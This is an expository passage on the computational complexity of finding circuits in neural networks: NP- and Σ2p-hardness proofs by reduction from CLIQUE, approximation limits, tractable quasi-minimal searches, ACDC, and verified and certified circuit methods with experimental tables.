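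That result doesn't directly undermine the hope that complete access to artificial networks will make their circuits easy to find. Adolfi and van Rooij, like Venkatakrishnan Ramaswamy in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* (2019), treated biological networks as general graphs. According to Adolfi and colleagues, such results can't inform circuit discovery in artificial networks. A problem can be hard for graphs in general and easy for a narrower class of them, so artificial networks needed their own proofs.

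In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues studied artificial networks, but they asked about inputs instead of circuits. One question was which features of an input are enough to fix the output, whatever values the other features take. If a model rejects a loan application, for example, the applicant's income and debts might guarantee the rejection regardless of age or address. Bassan, Amir and Katz later compared explanations of single decisions with explanations of a model's behaviour on all inputs, and the 2025 paper borrows that distinction for circuits. Bernardo Subercaseaux, a member of Barceló's team, had already listed the complexity of circuit questions as an open problem in his 2020 thesis.

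### The search as a computational problem

The 2025 proofs concern multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of layers of neurons and have no attention heads. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called a bias. It outputs the total if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. The final neuron instead outputs 1 if its total is positive and 0 otherwise, so the network gives a yes-or-no answer.

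A circuit here is a subset of the neurons, including the input and output neurons, together with all the connections among them. To run a circuit, a researcher deletes all neurons outside it, which amounts to zero ablation. Given a network $M$, an input $x$ and a whole number $u$, the basic query is to find a circuit $C$ with at most $u$ neurons whose output $C(x)$ equals the network's output $M(x)$, or to report that none exists. Without the limit $u$, the query would be trivial, because the whole network always qualifies.

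This query is local because the circuit has to match the model on only one given input, $x$. Circuit researchers normally want a match on a whole dataset, which is at least as hard, because a method that handles any dataset must also handle a dataset of one input. The global query has no given input and requires $C(x) = M(x)$ for every possible $x$.

A minimal circuit, in the strict sense, isn't always the smallest one. If a network contains two separate sufficient circuits, one with 5 neurons and one with 9, both might be minimal, but only the 5-neuron circuit could be the smallest.

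Many of the proofs concern the yes-or-no question of whether a circuit of the required size exists. Adolfi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a method for finding such circuits also answers this question, so if the question is hard to answer, finding a circuit is hard too.

### P, NP and NP-complete problems

Computer scientists usually count a problem as tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. If a method takes $n^2$ steps on a network of $n$ neurons, doubling the number of neurons quadruples the time, but if it takes $2^n$ steps, adding just one neuron doubles the time.

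NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" answer has evidence that someone can check in polynomial time, however long it took to find. The local circuit query is in NP. If someone claims that a network has a sufficient circuit of 50 neurons, they can list the neurons, and anyone can run that circuit on $x$ and compare its output with the full network's.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is NP-complete. Thousands of problems are known to be NP-complete, many of them practical ones like scheduling and planning delivery routes, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. Most computer scientists therefore believe that P and NP are different, although nobody has proved it.

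A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. Suppose an engineer wants to connect 20 towns with the least possible cable. There are $20^{18}$ (about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$) ways to connect them without loops, but she can find the best one quickly by repeatedly adding the shortest link that doesn't close a loop. So the number of subsets of attention heads in GPT-2 small, $2^{144}$, doesn't by itself show that circuit discovery is hard. Showing that requires a proof that no fast algorithm exists, assuming P ≠ NP.

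### The reduction from CLIQUE

The usual way to prove a problem hard is a reduction, a quick procedure that translates a problem already known to be hard into the new one. Adolfi and colleagues start from CLIQUE, an NP-complete problem that asks whether a given graph has a clique of size $k$. A graph is a set of vertices, some pairs of which are joined by an edge, and a clique is a set of vertices in which every pair is joined.

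Take a graph with $V$ vertices and $E$ edges. The reduction turns it into this network, in which every listed connection has weight 1 and all others have weight 0:

| Layer | Neurons | Bias | Takes input from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | the input $x$ |
| Vertex | one for each vertex, $V$ in all | 0 | the input neuron |
| Edge | one for each edge, $E$ in all | $-1$ | the neurons for its two endpoints |
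| Output | 1 | $-\left(\frac{k(k-1)}{2} - 1\right)$ | every edge neuron |

The network has $V + E + 2$ neurons. On the input $x = 1$, every vertex neuron outputs 1, and every edge neuron outputs $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If a circuit leaves out one endpoint of an edge, that edge neuron's total is only $1 - 1 = 0$, so it stays off. The output neuron's bias is set so that it outputs 1 only when at least $k(k-1)/2$ edge neurons are on. That number is how many pairs there are among $k$ vertices. (A graph with fewer edges than that obviously has no clique of size $k$, so there is no need to build a network for it.)

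Now ask whether the network has a sufficient circuit with at most

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2} + k + 2$$

neurons. If the graph has a clique of size $k$, the answer is yes. Keep the $k$ vertex neurons of the clique, the $k(k-1)/2$ edge neurons between them, and the input and output neurons. Every edge neuron in this circuit has both its endpoints, so exactly enough of them are on.

Conversely, suppose a sufficient circuit of that size exists. It must contain at least $k(k-1)/2$ edge neurons that are on, along with the vertex neurons for both endpoints of each edge. Fewer than $k$ vertices can't have that many edges between them, so the circuit contains at least $k$ vertex neurons, and the size limit allows no more than $k$. These $k$ vertices have $k(k-1)/2$ edges between them, one for every pair, so they form a clique.

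Two small graphs with vertices A, B, C and D illustrate this. The first is a triangle with an extra edge attached (AB, AC, BC and CD), and the second is a four-cycle (AB, BC, CD and DA). Both have four vertices and four edges, so each gives a network of $4 + 4 + 2 = 10$ neurons. For $k = 3$, the output neuron has a bias of $-2$ and the size limit is $3 + 3 + 2 = 8$.

In the first network, a researcher can delete the neurons for D and CD. The three remaining edge neurons are all on, so the output neuron's total is $3 - 2 = 1$ and the 8-neuron circuit gives the same answer as the full network. In the four-cycle, any three vertices have only two edges between them. Keeping only A, B and C leaves AB and BC on, so the total is $2 - 2 = 0$ and the output changes. Keeping three edge neurons on requires all four vertex neurons, so the smallest sufficient circuit has 9 neurons. The two networks are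 the same size and give the same output, but only the one with a triangle in its graph has an 8-neuron circuit.

Even a large graph can be translated into its network quickly. A fast method for finding small circuits in any MLP would therefore also give a fast way to find cliques, by running the method on the graph's network. Since CLIQUE is NP-complete, this would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. The local query is thus NP-hard and, because circuits are easy to check, NP-complete.

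The construction also shows how a simple search can miss the smallest circuit. Suppose a search like ACDC deletes neurons one at a time on a graph with a triangle ABC and a separate path D–E–F–G. With $k = 3$, the output stays on as long as three edge neurons are on. If the search deletes A first, four edge neurons are still on. It can then delete B, C and the triangle's edge neurons, which leaves the path, a circuit of 9 neurons. Deleting any of those would change the output, so the search stops there, even though the triangle gives a circuit of 8. It would have found the triangle if it had deleted D, E and F first. A large graph may have far too many deletion orders to try, and the reduction implies that no rule for choosing among them can be both fast and always right unless P equals NP.

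The network in this proof only copies its input, outputting 1 for 1 and 0 for 0. Anyone can describe its behaviour completely, and whoever built it also knows what each neuron does. Finding its smallest circuit is still hard, because the difficulty comes entirely from choosing a subset of neurons. The theorem is therefore about how hard it is to find the smallest circuit, which isn't always the same as how hard it is to understand the network.

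### One input or every input

The same network shows that the global query is NP-hard. The network has one input neuron, so it has only two possible binary inputs, and the clique circuit matches the network on both. But the global query is harder than this proof shows.

Global circuits are harder to check than local ones. A researcher can check a local circuit by running it on the given input, but a global circuit has to match the network on every input. A network with 100 binary inputs has $2^{100}$ possible inputs, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and there is no known quick way to confirm a match on all of them. The problem is to decide whether there is a circuit $C$ such that, for every input $x$, $C(x) = M(x)$. Chess puzzles often have a similar form, in which a player asks whether there is a move such that, for every reply, the position is winning. Problems with this "there is, for every"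 form make up $\Sigma_2^p$, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which is a ladder of complexity classes above P and NP.

In 2025, Adolfi and colleagues proved that the global sufficient-circuit query is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in that class. Their proof starts from the problem of finding how many terms can be dropped from an always-true logical formula without making it false in some case. For example, the formula "$p$, or not $p$, or $q$" is true whatever the truth values of $p$ and $q$, and only $q$ can be dropped, since "$p$ or not $p$" is always true. In the actual proof, each term combines three variables or their negations. The reduction builds a network that computes the formula, with a pair of neurons for each term. An extra neuron makes the output fail on some input if anyone deletes the neurons for a variable, so the only choice is which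 terms to keep. The network then has a small global circuit exactly when a few of the terms are enough to keep the formula always true.

The formula also shows why a local circuit can be much smaller than a global one. If $p$ and $q$ are both true, the term "$q$" is enough to give the right answer. A circuit that kept only that term would pass on every input where $q$ is true and fail when $q$ is false. Adolfi and colleagues think the gap in complexity partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset fail elsewhere, though a match on some inputs wouldn't guarantee a match on others even if both searches were easy.

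The gap also has a practical consequence. Because the local query is in NP, a researcher can efficiently translate it into a satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true. Solvers for these problems work reasonably well in practice, even though satisfiability is NP-complete. Complexity theorists don't expect the global query to have an equally compact translation.

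People most want a guarantee for safety, but the safety argument depends on global circuits, and finding those is the harder query. "Global" in these proofs means every possible combination of input values, including ones that would never occur. A guarantee about a narrower set of inputs might be enough for an engineer who could describe that set precisely.

### Other circuit queries

Besides the search for sufficient circuits, Adolfi and colleagues analyse searches for neurons to remove, fix or patch, and questions about how redundant a network is. In this table, $u$ is the size limit, and "local" means for a given input or finite set of inputs.

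| Query | What it asks | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | Which $u$ or fewer neurons give the same output alone? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Necessary circuit | Which $u$ or fewer neurons include at least one from every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ |
| Ablation | Which $u$ or fewer neurons change the output when removed? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ |
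| Clamping | Which $u$ or fewer neurons change the output when held at a fixed value? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ |
| Patching | Which $u$ or fewer neurons, with activations copied from a run on input $y$, make the output match the output on $y$? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ |
| Robustness | Does the output survive the removal of any $u$ neurons from a chosen set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in $\Pi_2^p$ |
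| Counting | How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |

"NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$" means that the problem's exact difficulty is unknown but lies between those two levels. Adolfi and colleagues don't settle whether a fast method can find a minimal sufficient circuit when the circuit can be any size. A few less demanding queries have fast algorithms.

The necessary-circuit query is easiest to understand with the imaginary model that has two identical subcircuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$. Suppose they share only the input and output neurons, which belong to every circuit and can be ignored here. No single hidden neuron is then in both subcircuits, but a pair with one hidden neuron from each meets the definition, and removing that pair disables the behaviour despite the redundancy.

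Ablation, which means removing neurons and looking at the output, is easy when a researcher tests one neuron at a time. It is on the list because it becomes hard when no single neuron matters but some combination does. Wang and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, where backup heads took over after they knocked out the name mover heads. To stop a behaviour like that, a researcher has to search through combinations, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with their size.

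Robustness is the reverse of ablation. A set of neurons is robust if removing any group of up to $u$ neurons from it preserves the output. A "no" answer is easy to prove, since one group whose removal breaks the output is enough. Problems with easily checked "no" answers form the class coNP, and $\Pi_2^p$ is its counterpart one level up in the polynomial hierarchy. No short proof is known for a "yes" answer, which is the one an engineer would hope for.

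Researchers could use a count of the circuits in a network to work out how likely a rough search is to find a good one. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists. The proof with the clique network also applies to counting, because each clique of size $k$ corresponds to exactly one circuit of the required size. A triangle with an extra edge gives one 8-neuron circuit. Five vertices that are all joined to one another contain ten triangles, so their network of $5 + 10 + 2 = 17$ neurons contains ten different 8-neuron circuits. By a theorem of the computer scientist Seinosuke Toda, a fast way of counting circuits would give a fast way to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including the global sufficient-circuit query.

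When many circuits are sufficient, finding one of them may well get easier, but there is then no obvious reason to call that one the explanation. In the 17-neuron network, all ten circuits have the same size and give the same outputs, so we can't use sufficiency or size to choose between them.

### Shallow networks and small circuits

If the difficulty came from large, deep networks, researchers could avoid it by studying shallow ones. They could also argue from the circuit hypothesis that circuits are small, so perhaps the search only has to be fast for small circuits.

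Complexity theorists call the precise version of this idea fixed-parameter tractability. Let $n$ be the size of the problem and $s$ some feature that stays small in practice, such as the number of neurons in the circuit. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in at most $f(s) \cdot n^c$ steps, where $c$ is a constant and $f$ can grow arbitrarily fast. For any fixed $s$, the number of steps then grows only polynomially with $n$. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $s = 10$, an algorithm that takes $2^s \cdot n$ steps needs about a million, which a computer can do quickly. One that takes $n^s$ steps needs $10^{30}$. Checking every possible circuit of $s$ neurons is roughly the second kind of algorithm, and researchers hope to replace it with the first kind.

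No fixed-parameter algorithm is known for CLIQUE with $k$ as the parameter. The problem is W[1]-hard, so such an algorithm would contradict the conjecture that the classes FPT and W[1] are different, which is similar in spirit to the conjecture that P and NP are different. The reduction from CLIQUE shows that finding circuits is hard in the same way. The clique network always has four layers, one input neuron, one output neuron, and weights of 0 or 1, and its largest bias and the size of the requested circuit depend only on $k$. A method that was fast whenever all of these quantities were small would therefore also find small cliques in large graphs quickly.

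So neither keeping networks shallow nor keeping circuits small makes the search tractable. Some of the other proofs need even fewer layers. Clamping is hard even in a network with a single hidden layer (one layer between input and output). Adolfi and colleagues also use a version of the clique network to strengthen the earlier results on inputs. Suppose the vertex neurons are the inputs, all set to 1. In the triangle with an extra edge, the values of A, B and C guarantee the output whatever D is, but in the four-cycle no three inputs guarantee it. Finding the smallest set of features that fixes an output is therefore hard even with one hidden layer, which is a tighter result than Barceló and colleagues had.

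The result about small circuits is probably the most important of these for the argument that science and society depend on circuit discovery. Even if mechanisms lie in small circuits, it doesn't follow that people can find them, though proponents sometimes argue as if it did. A large network can have an 8-neuron circuit for a behaviour, but the circuit's existence doesn't provide a general method for finding it much faster than by checking combinations of neurons.

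The layers of the clique network still grow in width. Limiting both depth and width makes the sufficient-circuit query fixed-parameter tractable, but only because it limits the total number of neurons. The algorithm in that proof tries every subset of neurons, which is infeasible for a network with even a few hundred.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that their results also bear on finding circuits of neurons in a transformer, because transformers contain MLP layers. That seems right for general-purpose methods, since adding attention heads around the MLP layers doesn't make those layers simpler. The results are less relevant to circuits like the one for indirect object identification, whose nodes are whole attention heads. Searching among 144 heads is a much smaller problem, which the proofs don't directly cover.

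### Approximate answers

An engineer might not care whether a circuit has 50 neurons or 53, and many NP-hard problems have fast algorithms that reliably come close to the best answer. Adolfi and colleagues therefore consider five kinds of approximation. Assuming conjectures like the ones above, they rule out all five for finding sufficient, necessary, ablated, clamped and patched circuits.

An additive guarantee means that a method's circuit has at most $d$ more neurons than the smallest one, for some fixed $d$. The 2024 paper by Adolfi and colleagues sketches an argument against such a guarantee. If a method always came within 5 neurons of the smallest circuit, it could be run on six copies of a clique network, joined so that a good circuit for the whole must contain a good circuit for each copy. The result would have at most 5 extra neurons in total, so the circuit in at least one copy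 would have none. That circuit would be the smallest possible for its copy, and its size would show whether the graph has the clique. The same argument works for any fixed $d$, with $d + 1$ copies.

A method has a multiplicative guarantee if the circuits it finds are always within a set percentage of the smallest possible size. For sufficient circuits, the proofs rule out a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which would give researchers a fast method for any percentage they chose, however small. They don't rule out a fast method that always finds a circuit within, say, twice the smallest size. Such a method would still be useful, because a circuit of 100 neurons is much easier to study than a network of a million, even if a circuit of 50 exists.

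The corresponding result for ablation is stronger. Unless FPT equals W[1], no fast method can guarantee finding a breaking set whose size is within any constant multiple of the smallest. The proof uses a problem called DOMINATING SET, which is like placing as few fire stations as possible on a map so that every town has one or is next to a town that does. The reduction builds a network with an input neuron for each town, in which the output changes only when the ablation disrupts every town's neighbourhood. The smallest set of neurons that does this is the same size as the smallest set of fire stations. Theorists have proved the same limit for DOMINATING SET, so it also applies to ablation. Similar proofs cover clamping and necessary circuits.

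The remaining three kinds of approximation allow for chance or occasional failure. The first is always fast and gives the right answer in all but a small number of cases. The second makes random choices and is right with high probability on every network. The third is always right and usually fast. The argument against these is only a sketch that relies on earlier theorems, and it applies to all the hard queries. The first kind limits the number of wrong answers among all possible networks of a given size, and the proofs don't show how many of the hard cases resemble the networks people train.

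The size guarantees all require the circuit's output to match the network's exactly. Circuit researchers routinely relax this requirement. Wang and colleagues accepted a circuit that reached 87% of the full model's performance, and ACDC tolerates a small change in the predictions at every step. The networks in many of the proofs output only 0 or 1, so on a single input the circuit's output either matches or doesn't. Adolfi and colleagues suggest studying approximation in the output as a separate problem. They note that continuous values sometimes make a problem much easier and sometimes make no difference. For instance, choosing the best quantities under linear constraints takes polynomial time when fractions are allowed, but is NP-complete when every quantity must be 0 or 1.

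## What the proofs leave possible: easier questions, special networks and certified circuits

Most of the hardness proofs concern circuits that have to be small. Some easier questions can be answered quickly and exactly, and Adolfi and colleagues argue that these answers are useful even though they reveal less than a minimal circuit would.

### Quasi-minimal circuits

Every neuron in a minimal circuit is a breaking point, so removing any one of them stops the circuit from giving the network's output. A quasi-minimal circuit also gives the network's output, but only one of its neurons is known to be a breaking point. The others might be essential or useless.

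A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find. Suppose a researcher removes a network's neurons one by one in some order. The full network gives the right output, and a network with no neurons cannot, so at some step removing a neuron must change the output from right to wrong. The neurons left just before that step form a quasi-minimal circuit, and the neuron removed at that step is its breaking point.

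The researcher can find a breaking point without testing every step. She starts with the network that has lost the first half of the neurons. If its output is still right, the rest of the sequence starts right and ends wrong, so it must contain a breaking point. If the output is wrong, the first half must contain one. She then tests the middle of that half and repeats the process. The search works even if the output switches between right and wrong many times along the sequence, as long as the stretch she is searching starts right and ends wrong. About 20 tests are enough for a network of a million neurons.

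Take the graph with a triangle ABC and a separate path D–E–F–G. For $k = 3$, its clique network has 15 neurons, and the output stays on as long as three edge neurons are on. If the order of removal is the vertex neurons A to G, then the edge neurons, then the input and output neurons, the search goes like this:

| Neurons removed | Edge neurons still on | Output | Where a breaking point must be |
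|---|---|---|---|
| First 7 (A to G) | 0 | wrong | among the first 7 |
| First 3 (A to C) | 3 | right | among the 4th to 7th |
| First 5 (A to E) | 1 | wrong | the 4th or 5th |
| First 4 (A to D) | 2 | wrong | the 4th, D |

The result is a circuit of 12 neurons with D as its breaking point. It still contains the neurons for the triangle's three edges, which are off and do nothing. Without them, it would be the minimal circuit of 9 neurons. The smallest circuit in the network has 8.

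The definition puts no limit on the size of a quasi-minimal circuit. Even the full network qualifies, because removing its output neuron always breaks it. If the input neuron were removed first, the search would return the whole network. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using a heuristic, such as gradients, to remove the neurons that seem least important first. The guarantee covers only the breaking point, so any reduction in size depends on the heuristic.

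The breaking point is also specific to the circuit. If a researcher removes the same neuron from the full network, a backup may take over, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small did. Minimal circuits have the same weakness.

A similar search works for patching. Suppose a researcher wants the network to respond to every input in a set $X$ as it responds to some other input $y$. Copying all the activations from the run on $y$ achieves this, and copying none of them doesn't, unless the outputs already matched. Between these extremes, the search can find a set of neurons that produces the target output on all of $X$ when patched, but fails if one particular neuron is left out. Such a set may be enough to steer a model, though a much smaller one might also have worked.

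Both results are local, and it is an open problem whether there is a fast way to find a quasi-minimal circuit that matches the network on every possible input.

### Selective neurons and small robustness checks

Another tractable query is the search for *gnostic neurons*, also called grandmother neurons, which respond to one particular concept. The researcher supplies a set of inputs that contain the concept, a set that don't, and a threshold. A neuron qualifies if its activation reaches the threshold on every input in the first set and on none in the second. Finding all such neurons takes one run of the network per input, plus comparisons of the activations with the threshold. The search stays fast if the researcher also requires that switching the neuron off changes some behaviour.

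Adolfi and colleagues list concept editing as a use for these neurons. But the result depends on the inputs the researcher thought to include. The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars could be mistaken for a cat neuron if the second set contained no cars. A list of selective neurons also isn't a circuit, because it leaves out how the neurons connect.

Checking robustness is tractable when the researcher only cares about a small set of components, because she can try removing every combination of them. The three name mover heads and eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small have $2^{11}$, or 2,048, combinations, which is easy to check, but 40 heads have about a trillion. A positive result means that the behaviour survives the loss of any group of these components up to the chosen size, which single ablations can't show. It doesn't cover components outside the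 set. The proof extends to every possible input only if the network also has few input neurons.

### Does ACDC find quasi-minimal circuits?

Adolfi and colleagues use quasi-minimality to explain the mixed record of ACDC, a method that goes through a network's connections one at a time and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the predictions. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the problems they proved hard, but they think it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why it sometimes gives interesting results, and why its circuits can contain unnecessary parts, fail on other inputs and vary a lot between tasks and settings.

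Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove results in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that help to test this reading. They analyse a greedy search that goes through the components once and deletes each one if the remaining circuit is still faithful by some fixed standard. They show that this search "visits" a quasi-minimal circuit. Whenever the search keeps a component, that component is a breaking point of the current circuit, but it may stop being one as the search deletes others.

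In a hypothetical model, heads A, B, C and D add 40, 15, −8 and −7 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 40. A circuit counts as faithful if its score is within 10 of that total. The search tests B first and keeps it, because deleting it would lower the score to 25. It then deletes C, which raises the score to 48. It keeps D, because deleting it would raise the score to 55, and it also keeps A. The final circuit is A, B and D, but B is no longer necessary, because A and D alone score 33, which is within 10 of the total.

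A more thorough version repeats the search until removing any single remaining component would break the circuit. Hadad and colleagues call such a circuit *locally minimal*. In this example, the search would delete B, then D, and end with A alone. A locally minimal circuit can still be much larger than necessary. If the only heads were A, B and one that added −15, removing either of the last two would shift the score by 15, so the search would keep both, even though removing them together would leave the score unchanged.

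The problem goes away if faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Then, if removing a component makes the circuit unfaithful at one step, that component will still be needed later, because further deletions can't restore faithfulness. Hadad and colleagues prove that in this case a single pass finds a minimal circuit in the strict sense. With $n$ components, that takes about $n$ checks, compared with roughly $\log n$ for a quasi-minimal circuit and up to about $n^2$ for the repeated search.

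The usual measures of how closely a circuit matches the full model aren't monotonic, so adding components can make the match worse. Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification came closer to the full model's performance without its backup and negative heads than with them. If the maximum allowed gap in performance were set between those two results, the smaller circuit would pass and the larger one would fail.

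Treating ACDC as a search for a quasi-minimal circuit explains its failures better than its successes. Quasi-minimality can't explain why the circuit ACDC found for continuing a sentence with a later year is so small, because the full network is quasi-minimal too. ACDC also doesn't limit the total change in the predictions, so its final circuit may not be faithful enough to count as quasi-minimal. With a limit on the total, ACDC would be the greedy search that Hadad and colleagues analyse.

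### Worst cases and trained networks

The hardness theorems leave open whether a fast method could work on the networks people train. The clique networks in the proofs have weights chosen to encode a difficult graph, and training may never produce anything like them.

Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis because little is known about the structure of these problems, so it makes sense to find out first what researchers can solve without extra assumptions. They also say that experiments suggest it gives a lower bound on difficulty in practice. This wording is surprising because the worst case is normally an upper bound. The hardest network of a given size is at least as hard to analyze as any trained network of that size, and the trained ones could all be easy.

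They may be right in one sense. The theorems already apply to perceptrons and to a single input, and the transformers and whole datasets that researchers work with are unlikely to be easier in general. But this comparison is still between worst cases.

They accept that trained networks could have internal structure, such as redundancy, that makes circuits easy to find. They think the evidence so far is against this, citing experiments that report circuits lacking faithfulness or minimality, and methods whose results disagree. That evidence is weak, because the failures could also come from poor methods or from behaviours that have no small circuit, and neither would show that the search itself is hard.

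To show that circuits are easy to find in trained networks, researchers would have to identify a property that makes the search fast, prove that it does, and then test whether trained networks have it. Monotonic faithfulness is a candidate, but GPT-2 small lacks it on at least one common measure. Researchers could look for evidence that the search is hard by taking trained networks small enough for an exact method to find the smallest circuit, and measuring how quickly the time grows with the size of the network. Steep growth for the best available methods would be good evidence, but a proof would need a mathematical description of the networks that training tends to produce.

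The choice of unit also limits what the theorems imply. Adolfi and colleagues treat each neuron as a unit because they think this better reflects how networks compute, although they note that larger blocks would simplify the search. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that a non-minimal circuit can become minimal when researchers divide its components into smaller units. For example, if one half of a head adds 3 to a score and the other half subtracts 3, the whole head is unnecessary, but removing either half alone changes the score.

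### Giving the search to a solver

Adolfi and colleagues prove that efficient translations of the local query into a satisfiability (SAT) problem exist, but they don't build or test one.

In the translation of a clique network, each neuron gets a variable that is true if the circuit keeps it. An edge neuron is on only if the circuit keeps it and both its endpoints. For $k = 3$, at least three edge neurons must be on, and at most eight variables may be true. A solver would find the 8-neuron circuit for the triangle with an extra edge, and would report that no assignment works for the four-cycle.

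That second answer is the main reason to use a solver. When ACDC returns a circuit of 68 edges, nobody knows whether one of 30 exists. A solver that finished could settle this. The same approach works for local ablation, clamping and patching. It could show, for instance, that no choice of five neurons to ablate would stop a behaviour on a given input.

In a trained network the weights are arbitrary numbers, so the formula has to encode all the arithmetic of running the circuit. The formula grows only polynomially, but it could still be enormous, and the solver might never finish. Solvers do well on many practical problems because those problems have structure that solvers can exploit. It remains an open question whether circuit problems from trained networks have such structure, but running a solver on them would investigate this directly.

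### Circuits with verified behaviour

Hadad and colleagues use a different kind of solver, a neural network verifier. Given a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output, a verifier tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the range. Engineers mostly use verifiers to show that tiny changes to an image can't change a classifier's answer.

To apply one to circuits, Hadad and colleagues join the full network $G$ and a copy of the circuit $C$ into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier then tries to prove that

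$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta$$

for every input $z$ within a small distance of the given images, where $f_C$ and $f_G$ are the two outputs and $\delta$ is the tolerance. This covers infinitely many inputs, so it is stronger than a local match, but it is far from a global one. The greedy search then deletes a component only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still meets the condition.

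They tested this on small image classifiers from the verification literature, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and images for guiding a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The components were neurons for MNIST and, for the other datasets, convolutional filters, which detect local patterns in an image. The baseline was the same search with the condition checked only on sampled inputs. The table gives averages over 100 batches, with one circuit per batch. "Robust" is the percentage of circuits that met the condition throughout the range.

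| Dataset | Sampling: size | Sampling: robust | Sampling: time | Verified: size | Verified: robust | Verified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 100% | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 100% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 100% | 180 s |

The 100% figures follow from the design, since the search never accepts a circuit without a proof. They are less informative than the findings that most of the ordinary circuits failed under tiny changes to the input and that a few extra components were enough to prevent this. The search with proofs was thousands of times slower, taking about 50 minutes per circuit for CIFAR-10.

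A second guarantee concerns patching. The verifier checks the circuit against every value the components outside it could take as the input varies over a range, instead of fixing those components at zero or at their averages. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean patching passed this test. The verified circuits were about the same size, though slightly smaller for MNIST, at 17 neurons compared with 19 or 20.

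Combining the two guarantees can make faithfulness monotonic, meaning that a faithful circuit stays faithful when components are added to it. Adding a component just lets it behave normally, and the circuit already works whatever the components outside it do. The proof requires the range for patching to include the range for inputs, and it must count any mixture of activations from different inputs as possible. Under these conditions, one greedy pass finds a minimal circuit.

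Hadad and colleagues look for the smallest circuit using *blocking sets*, groups of components whose removal breaks every circuit. A faithful circuit must include at least one member of each blocking set. If the blocking sets were {A}, {B, C} and {B, D}, the smallest choice would be A and B. When faithfulness is monotonic, the smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set is the smallest faithful circuit. Finding it is NP-complete, but solvers can often find it.

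Listing every blocking set would take too long, so the experiments covered only those with up to three components. These sets give a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs, the circuit from the greedy search was exactly that size, which proves that it was the smallest possible. This is evidence that networks can have structure that makes finding small circuits easier than in the worst case, although it comes from a few small networks. The quasi-minimal search was the fastest of the three methods and gave the largest circuits.

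Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. They expect their method to scale as verifiers improve.

### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

A circuit also depends on the examples that a researcher used to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to guarantee that small changes to those examples won't matter. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

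1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability $p$.
2. Run the discovery method on what is left, and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the experiments).
4. Keep a component if the method selected it in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, with a statistical margin for sampling error. Rule it out if the method left it out equally often, and otherwise abstain.

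The final circuit contains only the components that pass the test in step 4. The guarantee holds for up to $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

A changed example has no effect on a run that deletes it, and a run deletes all $r$ changed examples with probability $p^r$. The changes can therefore shift a component's share of the votes by at most $1 - p^r$. If the share was above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $p^r \ge 1.5 - \tau$.

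This argument proves that a component cannot go from certified in to certified out, or the reverse. Anani and colleagues claim slightly more, that the certified circuit itself stays the same. But with $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, one changed example can shift a component's share of the votes by up to 0.4, so the bound allows a share of 96% to fall to 56%. The component would still have a majority, but the procedure would abstain and leave it out of the circuit. Components on which the procedure first abstained have no guarantee and could enter the circuit.

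The experiments used bigger networks than Hadad and colleagues did. ResNet-101, an image classifier, had 3,840 candidate components, and GPT-2 small had 32,491 candidate edges. On GPT-2 small, the base method was EAP-IG. Its circuits and the certified ones both reached 100% accuracy on new prompts of the same kind, but the certified circuits needed fewer edges, 12.9% of the total instead of 30% for indirect object identification and 1% instead of 4% for the year task.

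For ResNet-101, the certified circuits averaged 95% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, compared with 83% for the baseline, and were about half the size. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, they reached 94%, while the baseline reached 60% and the full network only 7%. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that certification removes misleading components. In the circuit for digital watches, for example, the components that were kept responded to watch faces, and many of those that were dropped responded to wrists and hands.

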